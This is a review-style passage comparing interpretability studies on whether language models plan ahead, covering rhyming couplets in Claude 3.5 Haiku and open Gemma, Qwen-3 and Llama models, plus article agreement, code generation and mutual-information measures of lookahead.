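Lindsey and colleagues defend the term "planning". They argue that the model does more than predict its own later output, because it represents several possible endings and steering it towards one of them changes what it writes. They add that it works backwards from the ending to choose earlier words.

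The second ground is well supported. The evidence doesn't fully support the first, at least if "considers" means that the model compares the alternatives. The graph shows that features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time and that both lead towards the output. If the model had merely ranked the two rhymes by how well each fitted the topic, suppressing the stronger one would also have let the weaker one through. The experiments don't show the model working out what a line ending in "habit" would look like and rejecting it. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network, which drops one route after finding it blocked, comes closer to comparing alternatives.

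Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore does a modest kind of planning when it writes the couplet. It narrows the possible endings by sound, settles on one, and writes a short line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues expect that having one active feature for each candidate ending cannot represent more complicated plans, because no fixed set of features could cover them all. They suggest that features might combine to represent such plans, but do not know how. They also leave open whether planning appears gradually or suddenly as models grow, and whether models use the same mechanism to write in metre, compose paragraphs or write code as they do to rhyme.

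## Do other language models plan their rhymes?

Four teams have looked for planned rhymes in open models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, improvises its rhyme. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a "universal mechanism," present even in models with 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models plan couplets forward but not backward. According to Ma and Rui, only one of the 14 models they tested, Gemma-3-27B, relies on a rhyme stored at the line break.

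Three of the teams tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. Much of it comes from where each team intervened and what it counted as evidence that the middle of the line leads up to the rhyme.

### The carrot couplet in a small model

Nainani and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B the same first line as Haiku, ending in "grab it". The model continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, and "habit" was one of the two endings Haiku had represented at its line break.

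To find out how Gemma arrived at the word, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into features much as a transcoder does. For each token of the new line, they collected a set of features that accounts for at least 60% of the model's prediction. They counted a feature as a candidate plan if it directly promoted a word that came later in the line. They then suppressed the candidates, regenerated the line and checked the result against their criteria for planning.

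No candidate passed at any point in the line. Nainani and colleagues then looked by hand through the roughly 26,000 features behind "habit". One group responds to sounds such as "/t/" and "/et/", and another to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". The features that promote "habit" itself affected the output only at the final position. Their working hypothesis is that sound and theme combine at the end of the line to select the word, which is how Lindsey and colleagues had originally expected Haiku to rhyme.

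This result comes from one completion of one prompt by one small model, and the method could have missed a plan. The autoencoders cover only MLP outputs, and their developers trained them on the base model rather than the instruction-tuned one. The search was also limited to features that promote a particular word, so a feature for words that rhyme with "grab it" would count only if "habit" were among the tokens it promotes most. The result is evidence that Gemma-2-2B had not selected "habit" early, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model represented the rhyme sound in advance, which is closer to what the other three teams tested.

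### Changing the rhyme at the last word

Changing what a model represents at the last word of the first line can change its rhyme. Maar and colleagues did this in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Llama 3 families, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "king", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They computed steering vectors from 85 of these and tested on the other 20. For each of 20 pairs of rhyme families, they added the vector at a single token and sampled 1,000 second lines.

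Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most models then ended the line in the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed with the original line without steering. Unsteered, Gemma-2-9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering. Maar and colleagues report these rates for the layer and position where steering worked best.

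Hanna and Ameisen worked with features instead of averages. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, because models might have memorised real poems, and took each model's most likely second line. They used a pronouncing dictionary to check whether the two final words rhymed. Qwen-3 14B rhymed in about 60% of couplets, or 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". They then found the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and set them to −3 times their strength. In their place, they injected the rhyme features from a randomly chosen couplet with a different sound, at 7 times their strength.

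The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% counting shared vowels. These rates are lower than in Maar and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the automatic search found only some of the relevant features. Qwen-3 often represents a rhyme with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and the search could miss either.

Ma and Rui replaced the whole activation at the last word with the one from a prompt ending in a different word. They used five pairs of prompts, including one ending in "fright" and "fear", and sampled 20 completions for each. The replacement changed the rhyme in most completions for every model with at least 8 billion parameters, and for some much smaller ones.

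### A plan or a memory of the input?

These three teams agree that the end of the first line controls the rhyme. It is less clear whether this shows planning, because the last word of that line is part of the input. "Fright" ends in the sound "-ight" whether or not the model is about to write a poem, and even a model that doesn't plan ahead would need that sound to rhyme.

If researchers replace the rhyme sound inside a model and its final rhyme changes to match, that doesn't show that the model planned the rhyme. Suppose a model writes seven words of its second line without any regard to rhyme. At the eighth, it attends back to "fright", picks up the sound and writes "night". If researchers replace the sound at "fright" with that of "fear", the model will write "appear" instead. The same replacement would also produce "appear" in a model that used the sound from the start of the line and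 chose every word to suit it.

Maar and colleagues steer a model at a token and treat a predictable change in the rhyme as evidence that the model plans at that token. When that token is the last word of the first line, the change is not enough to show planning, because any model that uses the word as input would respond the same way. The argument also needs evidence from between the first line and the rhyme, which Maar and colleagues look for.

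Hanna and Ameisen used attribution graphs, for up to 100 successful couplets per model, to trace how Qwen-3 carries the rhyme sound to the end of the second line. One couplet reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model shows little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. They direct attention to the end of the first line, which other features mark, and attention copies the features for "-ayed" into the second line. Those features stay active until the model writes a word with that sound.

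To test this, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the features that signal an approaching line end, starting three tokens into the second line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two tokens too early. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed these features, the larger models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets they had previously rhymed correctly, although the text stayed fluent. Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line had a similar effect.

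This mechanism is more like looking up a stored sound than following a plan. It still differs slightly from pure improvisation, because the sound is available a few tokens before the model needs it.

The circuit that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma-2-9B also seems to act late. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second, but they contribute much to the model's predictions only at certain tokens, usually towards the end of the line. In four couplets, the researchers steered the model, recorded the two heads' outputs, and copied only those into an unsteered run. This reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the choice of the next words, so the heads carry most of the rhyme information at those points. Neither team's circuit is evidence that a model chooses all the words of a line to suit its rhyme.

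### What the line break adds

A line break has no sound, so a model that stores a rhyme there has moved that information from the word where it arose to a position where it will be useful.

Ma and Rui first tested whether probes predicted the coming rhyme word more accurately from the activation at the line break than from the first token the model wrote after the break. The difference in accuracy grew with model size in all three families they studied. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3 it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models.

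They then patched the activations of one token at a time, at every layer. The table gives the percentage of completions, out of 100 per figure, that used the other prompt's rhyme.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37 | 1 |
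| Gemma-3-4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Gemma-3-27B is the only model in which changing the activation at the line break substantially affects the rhyme. In the largest Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models, a probe can decode the rhyme from that activation, but changing it does not affect the rhyme. The information may be there only because, at the break, the model attends to the preceding words.

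In Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer at a time showed that changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme in early layers. Around layer 30 of 62 this stops working, and changing the line break starts to work instead. The effect peaks at layer 33, where 63% of completions take the new rhyme (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The natural interpretation is that the model copies the sound to the line break at about that depth and uses the copy to write the second line, so later changes to the original word have little effect. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. In Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last word kept its influence throughout the layers.

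They also ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word, to find the heads that do the copying. Replacing the output of a single head, or of the top three together, had no measurable effect. Replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of completions.

A stricter experiment changed only the last word, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted just those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The rate rose to 57%, about 90% of what replacing the whole activation at the best layer had achieved. The same procedure had no effect with random sets of heads or with heads chosen for attending to the comma. Replacing MLP outputs also had no effect, so attention does the copying.

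The 63% figure comes from five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates at that layer ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors computed from 1,000 prompts in ten rhyme schemes. Steering at the line break succeeded in 85% to 95% of cases between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3-27B, and again did almost nothing in Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3.1-70B. The difference between the models is therefore much better established than the exact rate.

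Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma-3-27B was an exception, since steering at the line break had a pronounced effect. They found the same in Gemma-2-9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

In Gemma-2-9B they also found a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it tended to be active at the line break after the first line but not after the second, when no further rhyme was due. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B responded to the words but not to the line break. The Gemma feature is better evidence of preparation than any representation at the last word, because its activity at the break depends on whether a rhyme is still to come. It also affects the output. For a first line ending in "weep", the researchers steered the model at the line break from that rhyme's feature towards the "night" feature, and 832 of 1,000 completions took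 the new rhyme.

Even Gemma-3-27B does not rely only on the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both, and the model failed to rhyme and plan well only when they blocked both. Since it could rhyme without access to the last word, the line break must naturally hold enough information, without any outside vector. This partly answers Ma and Rui's doubt about their own result, that a representation at the break might influence the text only when someone inserts it. The model can also rhyme without access to the break, so the original information at the last word remains available as a backup, and the handoff describes which copy prevails when the two disagree.

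Jacopin's injections at the line break had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 lines from small open models. He acknowledges that his features might not have been able to engage a more abstract plan, such as one for a sound.

### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

Ma and Rui can't answer this from their experiment, because their prompts contained the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and they scored only the final rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen examined the middle of the line, as did Maar and colleagues.

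The two teams agree that steering the rhyme changes some of the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens the steered line shared with the original before diverging. Steered lines diverged earlier than lines resampled without steering in the Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in the two smallest models.

Even when a line's rhyme changes, though, its earlier words may not lead up to the new rhyme, and the teams tested for this differently. Maar and colleagues deleted the last word of a couplet's second line and gave the model the rest of that line without the first line. They checked how often the model filled the gap with a word from the intended rhyme family. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, deleted the last word of the second, and steered the model towards the new rhyme while it filled the gap. They compared the middle words written under steering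 with the original ones.

A couplet from Maar and colleagues shows how the two tests differ. Gemma-2-9B continued "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it favoured the ending "sun and rain". In the regeneration test, the model is given only "And stood for years, enduring sun and", and "rain" is a likely next word. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, it would also be given the line about the house, and steering would push it towards "-ain" whatever the middle words were. The original words "enduring every" might lead to an "-ain" rhyme just as well, since they can be followed by a word such as "strain".

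| | Regeneration test | Hanna and Ameisen's test |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Removed | Kept |
| Steering while filling the gap | Off | On |
| Comparison | How often other rhyme families appear | The original middle words |
| Result | Above chance in every model | Steered words no better than the originals |

Both results can be true. With the first line gone, the middle words are the only clue to the rhyme, so the regeneration test can detect even a small bias in them. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model also gets the rhyme from another source, which could hide a small bias. But steering had succeeded in only about 40% of complete lines, which probably left some room for improvement, so a difference should have appeared if the models had strongly shaped the middle of the line to suit the new rhyme.

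Hanna and Ameisen also gave the model the original first line and the middle words written under steering, then had it finish the couplet with the steering off. It returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, so the new middle words did not force the new ending. With the original middle words the rate was near 100%, but this comparison is of little use because the researchers had selected couplets that rhymed, and a model that always takes its most likely token will write the same word again.

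The regeneration test may detect the subject of the couplet as well as its sound. First lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" are often about the sky or the dark, and a second line on the same subject can easily lead to "night" without any planning for the rhyme. Steering might not remove this problem, because the average activation over such lines could include their subject. Ma and Rui's pairs, such as "fright" and "fear", would make a better test because the two words have nearly the same meaning but different sounds. Someone would still have to use them to study the middle of the line.

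The regeneration test also does not show how far ahead the model prepares. If a line ends in "the day and the night", deleting the last word leaves a phrase that makes "night" likely. A model that began preparing three words before the end would do as well on the test as one that prepared from the start of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen found this kind of short-range preparation in a few of their couplets. Most of the graphs for Qwen-3 14B contained only rhyme-sound features in the second line, but some had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night". They call these cases candidates for local planning, meaning planning for a short phrase.

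Local planning could explain most of what both teams found. The models may usually write most of a line freely, then choose the last few words to suit the rhyme. Planning this way would beat chance in the regeneration test but would add little in a test that already supplies the rhyme.

### How the verdicts follow from the tests

The four verdicts are easier to compare when set beside the tests behind them.

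| Study | What it changed | What it required for planning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Features that promote a particular later word | The next token, a token in between and the later word all change | Gemma-2-2B improvises |
| Maar and colleagues | The activation at the last word or line break | The line takes the new rhyme, and its words favour that rhyme more than chance | All 23 models plan |
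| Hanna and Ameisen | Rhyme-sound features at the end of the first line | The line takes the new rhyme, and its words favour it more than the original words do | Qwen-3 plans forward but not backward |
| Ma and Rui | The activation at the last word or line break | Changing the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B has a planning site there |

A model could store the sound "-ight" at the word "fright", retrieve it near the end of the next line, and only then choose a word. Researchers would describe this model in four ways, all of which could be correct. Nainani and colleagues would call it improvisation, because no early feature represents the final word. Hanna and Ameisen would call it forward planning, because a representation of the sound causes a later word with that sound. Ma and Rui would find no planning site at the line break. Maar and colleagues would find that steering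 works, but their verdict on planning would depend on whether the last few words before the rhyme suited it slightly better than chance.

Hanna and Ameisen's forward condition is easy to meet in rhyming because the "concept" can be a sound already present in the first line. The backward condition is the main way to distinguish a plan from a memory of that sound. Maar and colleagues use a chance baseline, which is a low bar for that condition, so their claim that planning is "universal" holds only for a weak kind of planning. Still, they found it in all 23 models, which means that even small models adjust something before the rhyme.

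The experiments on Haiku went further and found plans for specific words. Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma models, steering them at the line break towards "night" or "light". These words rhyme with each other, so steering between them should work only if the model represents a particular word there. With a first line ending in "tight", steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that plans for specific words may emerge as models get larger. The evidence is tentative, because the test covers one first line and two models, and they built the steering vectors from a handful of prompts.

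Gemma-3-27B is the open model most like Haiku. It stores a rhyme at the line break and uses it, and steering there changes the middle of the line about as much as steering at the last word. The evidence for Gemma-2-9B is similar, though it seems to plan mostly the sound.

### Size and model family

Two studies, by Maar and colleagues and by Hanna and Ameisen, measured unaided rhyming at several model sizes, and in both, larger models generally rhymed better. Interventions on the rhyme also usually work better in larger models. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhyme better than their base versions and score higher on the measures of planning. Hanna and Ameisen found the clearest gain with size in forward planning. Results on their test of backward planning improve slightly at 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not enough to change the conclusion.

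Larger models do not seem to prepare their rhymes much earlier in the line. Maar and colleagues measured the first position in the second line where steering changed the model's preferred next token, and this position varied much less with model size than their other measures. Among models that already rhymed reliably, preparing earlier did not necessarily produce better rhymes, and some models wrote the rhyming word before the line should have ended.

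Whether a model uses the line break depends on more than its size. Gemma-2-9B uses it, but the larger and newer Gemma-3-12B does not. Within Gemma-3, the effect appears somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters, but Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3.1-70B show no sign of it.

One possible reason is that Gemma models, unlike Qwen-3 and Llama-3, keep the comma and the line break as separate tokens. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also do this, and they do not use the break. Most of the example first lines that Maar and colleagues print do not end in a comma, which removes this difference, yet steering there still had little effect on the Qwen-3 and Llama models.

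Gemma also has a larger vocabulary, so more rhyming words are single tokens, 67% to 72% compared with 51% for Llama and Qwen-3. When Maar and colleagues kept only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model, their main measures of rhyming and regeneration barely changed. Ma and Rui leave open whether the difference between models comes from architecture or training.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan backward only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their training loss. Rhyming gives a model little reason to learn this, since it can look back at the word it must rhyme with whenever it needs the sound. This could explain why large models can rhyme without a plan at the line break, but not why Gemma-3-27B has one.

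## Do language models plan ahead outside poetry?

Grammar is sometimes a cleaner test of planning than rhyme. English speakers say "an accountant" but "a therapist", so a model has to write the article before the word that determines it. Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks around dependencies like this and found that Qwen-3 14B does some backward planning on them, though it did little in couplets.

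### Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming

Each prompt leads to one particular word, and the word just before it has to agree.

| Task | Example prompt | Next word | Planned word | Size of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | an | accountant | 353 need "a", 105 need "an" |
| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | is | 1 | 360 |
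| el/la (Spanish) | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) | el | pulpo (octopus) | 223 need "el", 188 need "la" |

A model that always writes "a" would get most of the first task right without planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall separately for each form. Recall for "an" is the share of prompts needing "an" on which the model writes it.

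Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the two smallest models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) had zero recall because they always wrote "a". Recall for "an" rose at 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 0.8 at 14 billion. On the second task, the two smallest models failed when the answer was "is", the 4-billion model scored just below chance, and the models with 8 billion or more parameters were perfect. In Spanish, recall for "la" improved with size but never exceeded 0.6.

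The small models can work out the number of animals, but they don't use it one word earlier, when choosing the verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the correct number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still gave the correct number and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models instead tended to write "1" to match a wrong "is", even though that made the arithmetic wrong.

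### What happens when the planned word is removed

To find out how the successful models choose the article, Hanna and Ameisen made attribution graphs for the prompts. In Qwen-3 14B, the prompt about financial records activates features for "accountant" at the word "is", before the model has written the article. These features activate others for saying "an", which make that token more likely.

They then changed the planning features in the original models. A program selected features that were active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded mainly to texts containing it. They set these features to zero on prompts a model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five on prompts it had answered incorrectly.

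Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely, with slightly larger gains in larger models. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a", which suggests that "a" is the default and that a model needs the planned noun mainly to override it. Removing randomly chosen features occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them never improved it.

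Multiplying the features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often chose the wrong article unaided. Those models had many planning features active when they answered correctly and noticeably fewer when they failed. Mid-sized models therefore seem to have the link from noun to article already, but they do not always activate the noun strongly enough to use it. Hanna and Ameisen call these circuits "nascent".

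Changing planning features had almost no effect in the Spanish task, because the models had few of them. The features that did appear responded to the planned word in English, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may be weak in languages other than English and Chinese.

### Is this more than an association between two words?

A simpler possible explanation of the result is that a feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly because the two words often occur together. If something else in the model promoted both "a" and "an" whenever an article was due, this small increase would be enough to decide between them, without a separate step in which the model used the noun to work out the article.

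Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, so the planning features could affect the output directly but not through the features for saying "an". Setting the planning features to zero did less damage than before, and multiplying them hurt performance as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through the intermediate features.

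They also amplified planning features in the middle of children's stories, where no article was due. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This is further evidence against a direct link, but it also shows how limited the ability is. A representation of "accountant" affects the article only where the context already calls for one.

Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single expression that takes several tokens, like a name. Writing "an" would then start the expression rather than prepare for a later word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan when they write "there is 1 dog left", and "is 1" is much less likely to be stored as a unit. This is a good reply, although it uses evidence from one task to defend planning in another. The article task also provides some evidence against the objection. When given the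 wrong article, the models still wrote the intended noun in up to 30–40% of cases, which would be odd if they knew the noun only as part of a fixed expression.

The direct link may play a larger part in Chinese. A Chinese noun that follows a number needs a measure word that suits it, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Using ten prompts, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one planned noun and injected those for another. The measure word changed to suit the new noun in 20% to 52.2% of cases, generally more often in larger models. When they froze the other features, the effect was still about half as large. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features promote them directly. Judging by these proportions, the same model may rely on a separate step in one language and partly on association in another, though ten prompts are too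 few to settle this.

### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the use of "a" and "an" in question answering, with the same 23 open models as in their rhyme experiments. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". For each noun, they computed a steering vector from 13 questions that strongly suggested it as the answer, and used five others for testing. They also wrote seven neutral questions per pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either noun could answer.

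Maar and colleagues added the vector at a single token near the end of the question. In every model, this made the target noun more common in the answers, and the article changed to match. For example, steering from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a" made "an" rarer and "a" more common, even though the model writes the article before the noun. Steering worked quite well on neutral questions. On questions that strongly suggested the other noun, the target noun still appeared far less often than it does when the question calls for it. They think the model may spread the planned answer over several tokens and layers, so that changing one is not enough.

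Maar and colleagues tested many more models than Hanna and Ameisen did, but their results are less specific about the cause. Their steering vector is the average difference between questions whose answers begin with "an" and questions whose answers begin with "a". It could carry information about the article as well as the noun, and steering might change each separately. The check with frozen features addresses this problem for Qwen-3, but Maar and colleagues made no equivalent check for articles.

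Researchers tested steering on verbs in Gemma-3-27B with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", where the answer had to begin "Now there". On this question, steering towards "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. To check whether the number simply followed from the verb, they put "is" into the answer without steering, and the model never went on to write "1". The steering vector must therefore have carried some information about the number too.

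Most of their questions gave less clear results. For one of the two answers in the test, steering changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. For the other, it changed the verb in 9.4% and the number in 9.0%. Maar and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

### Planning in computer code

Code contains many dependencies between distant tokens, so it is a natural place to look for longer-range planning. Nainani and colleagues used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 short Python tasks with tests to check each answer. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which had improvised its rhyme for the carrot couplet, solved 120 of them. They analysed the first 60 by suppressing features that promote a later token, as they had done with the couplet.

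In one task, the model has to sort a list of school subjects and marks by mark. Each item is a pair such as ('English', 88). The model writes

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from zero, so x[1] refers to the second element of each pair, the mark. Just before the model writes the comma after "sorted(marks", features at the word "sorted" already promote the token "1", which comes eight tokens after the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed these features, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, so the program sorted by subject name and failed its tests. They conclude that the model writes the comma because it plans to specify the second element.

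The example meets their definition, and the digit 1 appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model was not just copying it. However, the features are in the first layer, where the network has done very little computation. They may reflect a general association between sorting and this common piece of code rather than a decision about this particular list. The paper also reports no control in which unrelated features were suppressed this strongly, so it is unclear whether that would have had the same result.

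In another example from Nainani and colleagues, the model is asked for a function that computes the nth tetrahedral number, and it writes the formula (n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6. They claim that the model is already planning for the "2" in this formula at the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But a transformer cannot read ahead in its prompt, so at "find" the model has not yet seen which number it has to compute. The features they identified there therefore cannot be a plan for this formula, and suppressing them may have changed the answer for some other reason.

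In the most convincing case, the model must write a program that forms the largest possible number from a list of digits, so that 1, 2 and 3 give 321. It begins its solution with "digits.sort()". After the model has read the whole task, and just before it writes "digits", a feature in a later layer (17 of 26) already promotes "sort". When the researchers removed this plan by suppressing the "sort" features, the model took a different but coherent approach, beginning with "max_num = 0" and writing a program that finds the largest single digit.

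Of the 60 tasks, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They don't break down the other 36, but say that ambiguous cases took up much of their effort. They label some of these "can't say" because the supposedly planned token is already in the model's input, so the model might be attending to it there. In a task about divisible numbers, the planned token was "for", which the model had used earlier in its program. In other cases, suppressing the features produced nonsense, such as line after line of quotation marks, which might mean the intervention had broken the model.

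Within a single program, Gemma could also switch between planning for a later token and improvising, and Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when it did each. Many tokens in a program follow from the ones just before them, so constant planning would be surprising. But only 24 of the 60 tasks were classified, and some of those examples are doubtful, so the ratio of 13 to 11 is not a reliable estimate of how often the model plans when it writes code.

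### Does instruction tuning teach models to plan?

Instruction tuning might encourage planning, since it trains models to complete whole tasks. Nainani and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with its base version on 24 tasks classified as planning or improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been on planning tasks only about 1% of the time. However, the planning tasks may just be harder. The tuned model's perfect score also isn't evidence that tuning helped, because the researchers chose only tasks it had solved.

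The base model failed on the tetrahedral numbers even though it had features for "2", which leads to the right formula. It also had features for a minus sign, which leads to the wrong one, 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model produced the correct formula. On the largest-number task, the base model represented "max" instead of "sort" and wrote the wrong kind of program from the start. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose the right target but does not create planning.

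In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, the effect of instruction tuning depended on the task. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, base Qwen-3 models were slightly better than tuned ones at choosing "an". On the arithmetic task, only the tuned models reached a high recall of "is", although the base models could also work out the number. Hanna and Ameisen note that sentences like those in the article task are common in ordinary text, whereas instruction tuning puts more emphasis on mathematics.

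Maar and colleagues found that steering towards an answer worked better in instruction-tuned models on neutral questions, but they found no clear pattern on other questions. All three studies found signs of planning in base models, so planning probably doesn't begin with instruction tuning, though tuning seems to improve it on the kinds of task included in the training. Some planning can also develop under teacher forcing, even though teacher forcing gives the model little reason to prepare for later tokens.

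### How far ahead, and how many possibilities?

In the agreement tasks, the planned word comes two tokens after the end of the prompt, the shortest distance that Hanna and Ameisen's definition allows. The targets in the code examples are between two and about a dozen tokens away, but the longest distance comes from the tetrahedral numbers example, which is doubtful.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models can prepare a phrase in ordinary prose. They took features that had promoted a rhyme word before the model wrote it, and amplified them while the model continued fragments of children's stories. Without amplification, one story continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it". When they amplified the features for "night", it became "She saw a cat in the night". Amplifying the features for "dream" produced phrases such as "a recurring dream".

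This happened more often in larger models, but even in Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, remained coherent and adapted the words before it. The features were also amplified to three to seven times their normal strength, so the experiment shows what the model can do with such a representation, not how often it forms one. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features promote common phrases ending in the word. If so, the model would be planning a few words at a time.

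These methods all begin with a particular later word. *Internal Planning in Language Models* measures more generally how much a model's state before it writes anything has in common with its states later on. Comparing the activations directly would be impractical because there are so many numbers, so the researchers trained a separate network to summarise each group of activations as one of a limited set of codes. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated their mutual information,

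I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. If the two are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), the logarithm is zero, and so is the total. If there are two equally common codes on each side and they always match, the mutual information is one bit, because knowing one code settles the other.

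The result also depends on how many codes the summary network can use and what it leaves out. The researchers therefore divide each value by the largest in the same experiment and compare values only within that experiment. They state that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning. Unlike a probe, the method trains no classifier to find the answer, so the score cannot come from a classifier's own computation. But the activations before and after the model starts writing both depend on the same prompt, so they can share information even if the model prepared nothing. The method also averages over many texts, so it cannot show whether the model planned in a particular one.

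The researchers applied it to an artificial grammar, path-finding and natural text. How far ahead a model's initial state carried information depended on the task. This fits the results on articles and code, where models prepare for a later word when an earlier one depends on it. Training models to predict several tokens at once made them only slightly less myopic.

The initial state also contained more information about a correct path that the model did not take than about an incorrect one. This difference shrank on longer paths and varied with the quality of the model. A model can therefore retain information about other correct continuations when it selects one.

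The base Gemma model had two competing formulas for tetrahedral numbers. Suppressing one led the model to use the other, much as suppressing "rabbit" led Claude 3.5 Haiku to write "habit". Neither experiment tested whether the model compares where each candidate would lead.

Blocksworld is a classic puzzle in which the player moves blocks one at a time to reach a given arrangement. It would be a more demanding test, since one move can interfere with a later one. Men, Cao and colleagues used it in *Unlocking the Future* (2024), an early study of lookahead inside language models. Maar and colleagues cite that study among the works that found representations of planning in specific models.

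### One mechanism or many?

Steering changed both rhymes and articles in every model, so Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as a general mechanism. However, their component analysis suggests that rhyming and question answering use separate circuits. In Gemma-2-9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions, and a different head, in layer 39, seems to matter most.

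Hanna and Ameisen found a similar difference in Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model uses an upcoming noun to choose its article but does not use an upcoming rhyme to choose the words in the middle of a line. They describe its abilities as piecemeal. Whether a model plans on a task depends on the size of the model, the difficulty of the task, and how much doing the task well reduces the training loss. Articles appear in almost every sentence and couplets are much rarer, so a model gains more from learning to choose articles well.

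In these tasks, the model represents a later word with the same features it uses for that word everywhere else, and other features use this representation to produce a suitable earlier word. The model can represent any word it knows this way, but it has to learn how to choose the earlier word separately for each kind of dependency, since the rule that turns "accountant" into "an" doesn't help it decide that a list needs sorting. This explains why the model failed the Spanish task even though it represented some of the nouns, and why amplifying a noun in a story rarely produced its article.

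If this is right, a test on one task gives little evidence about planning on another. A model that improvises its rhymes may still plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an", as Qwen-3 14B largely does. To find out whether a model plans in another setting, such as persuading a reader, researchers would have to test it there.

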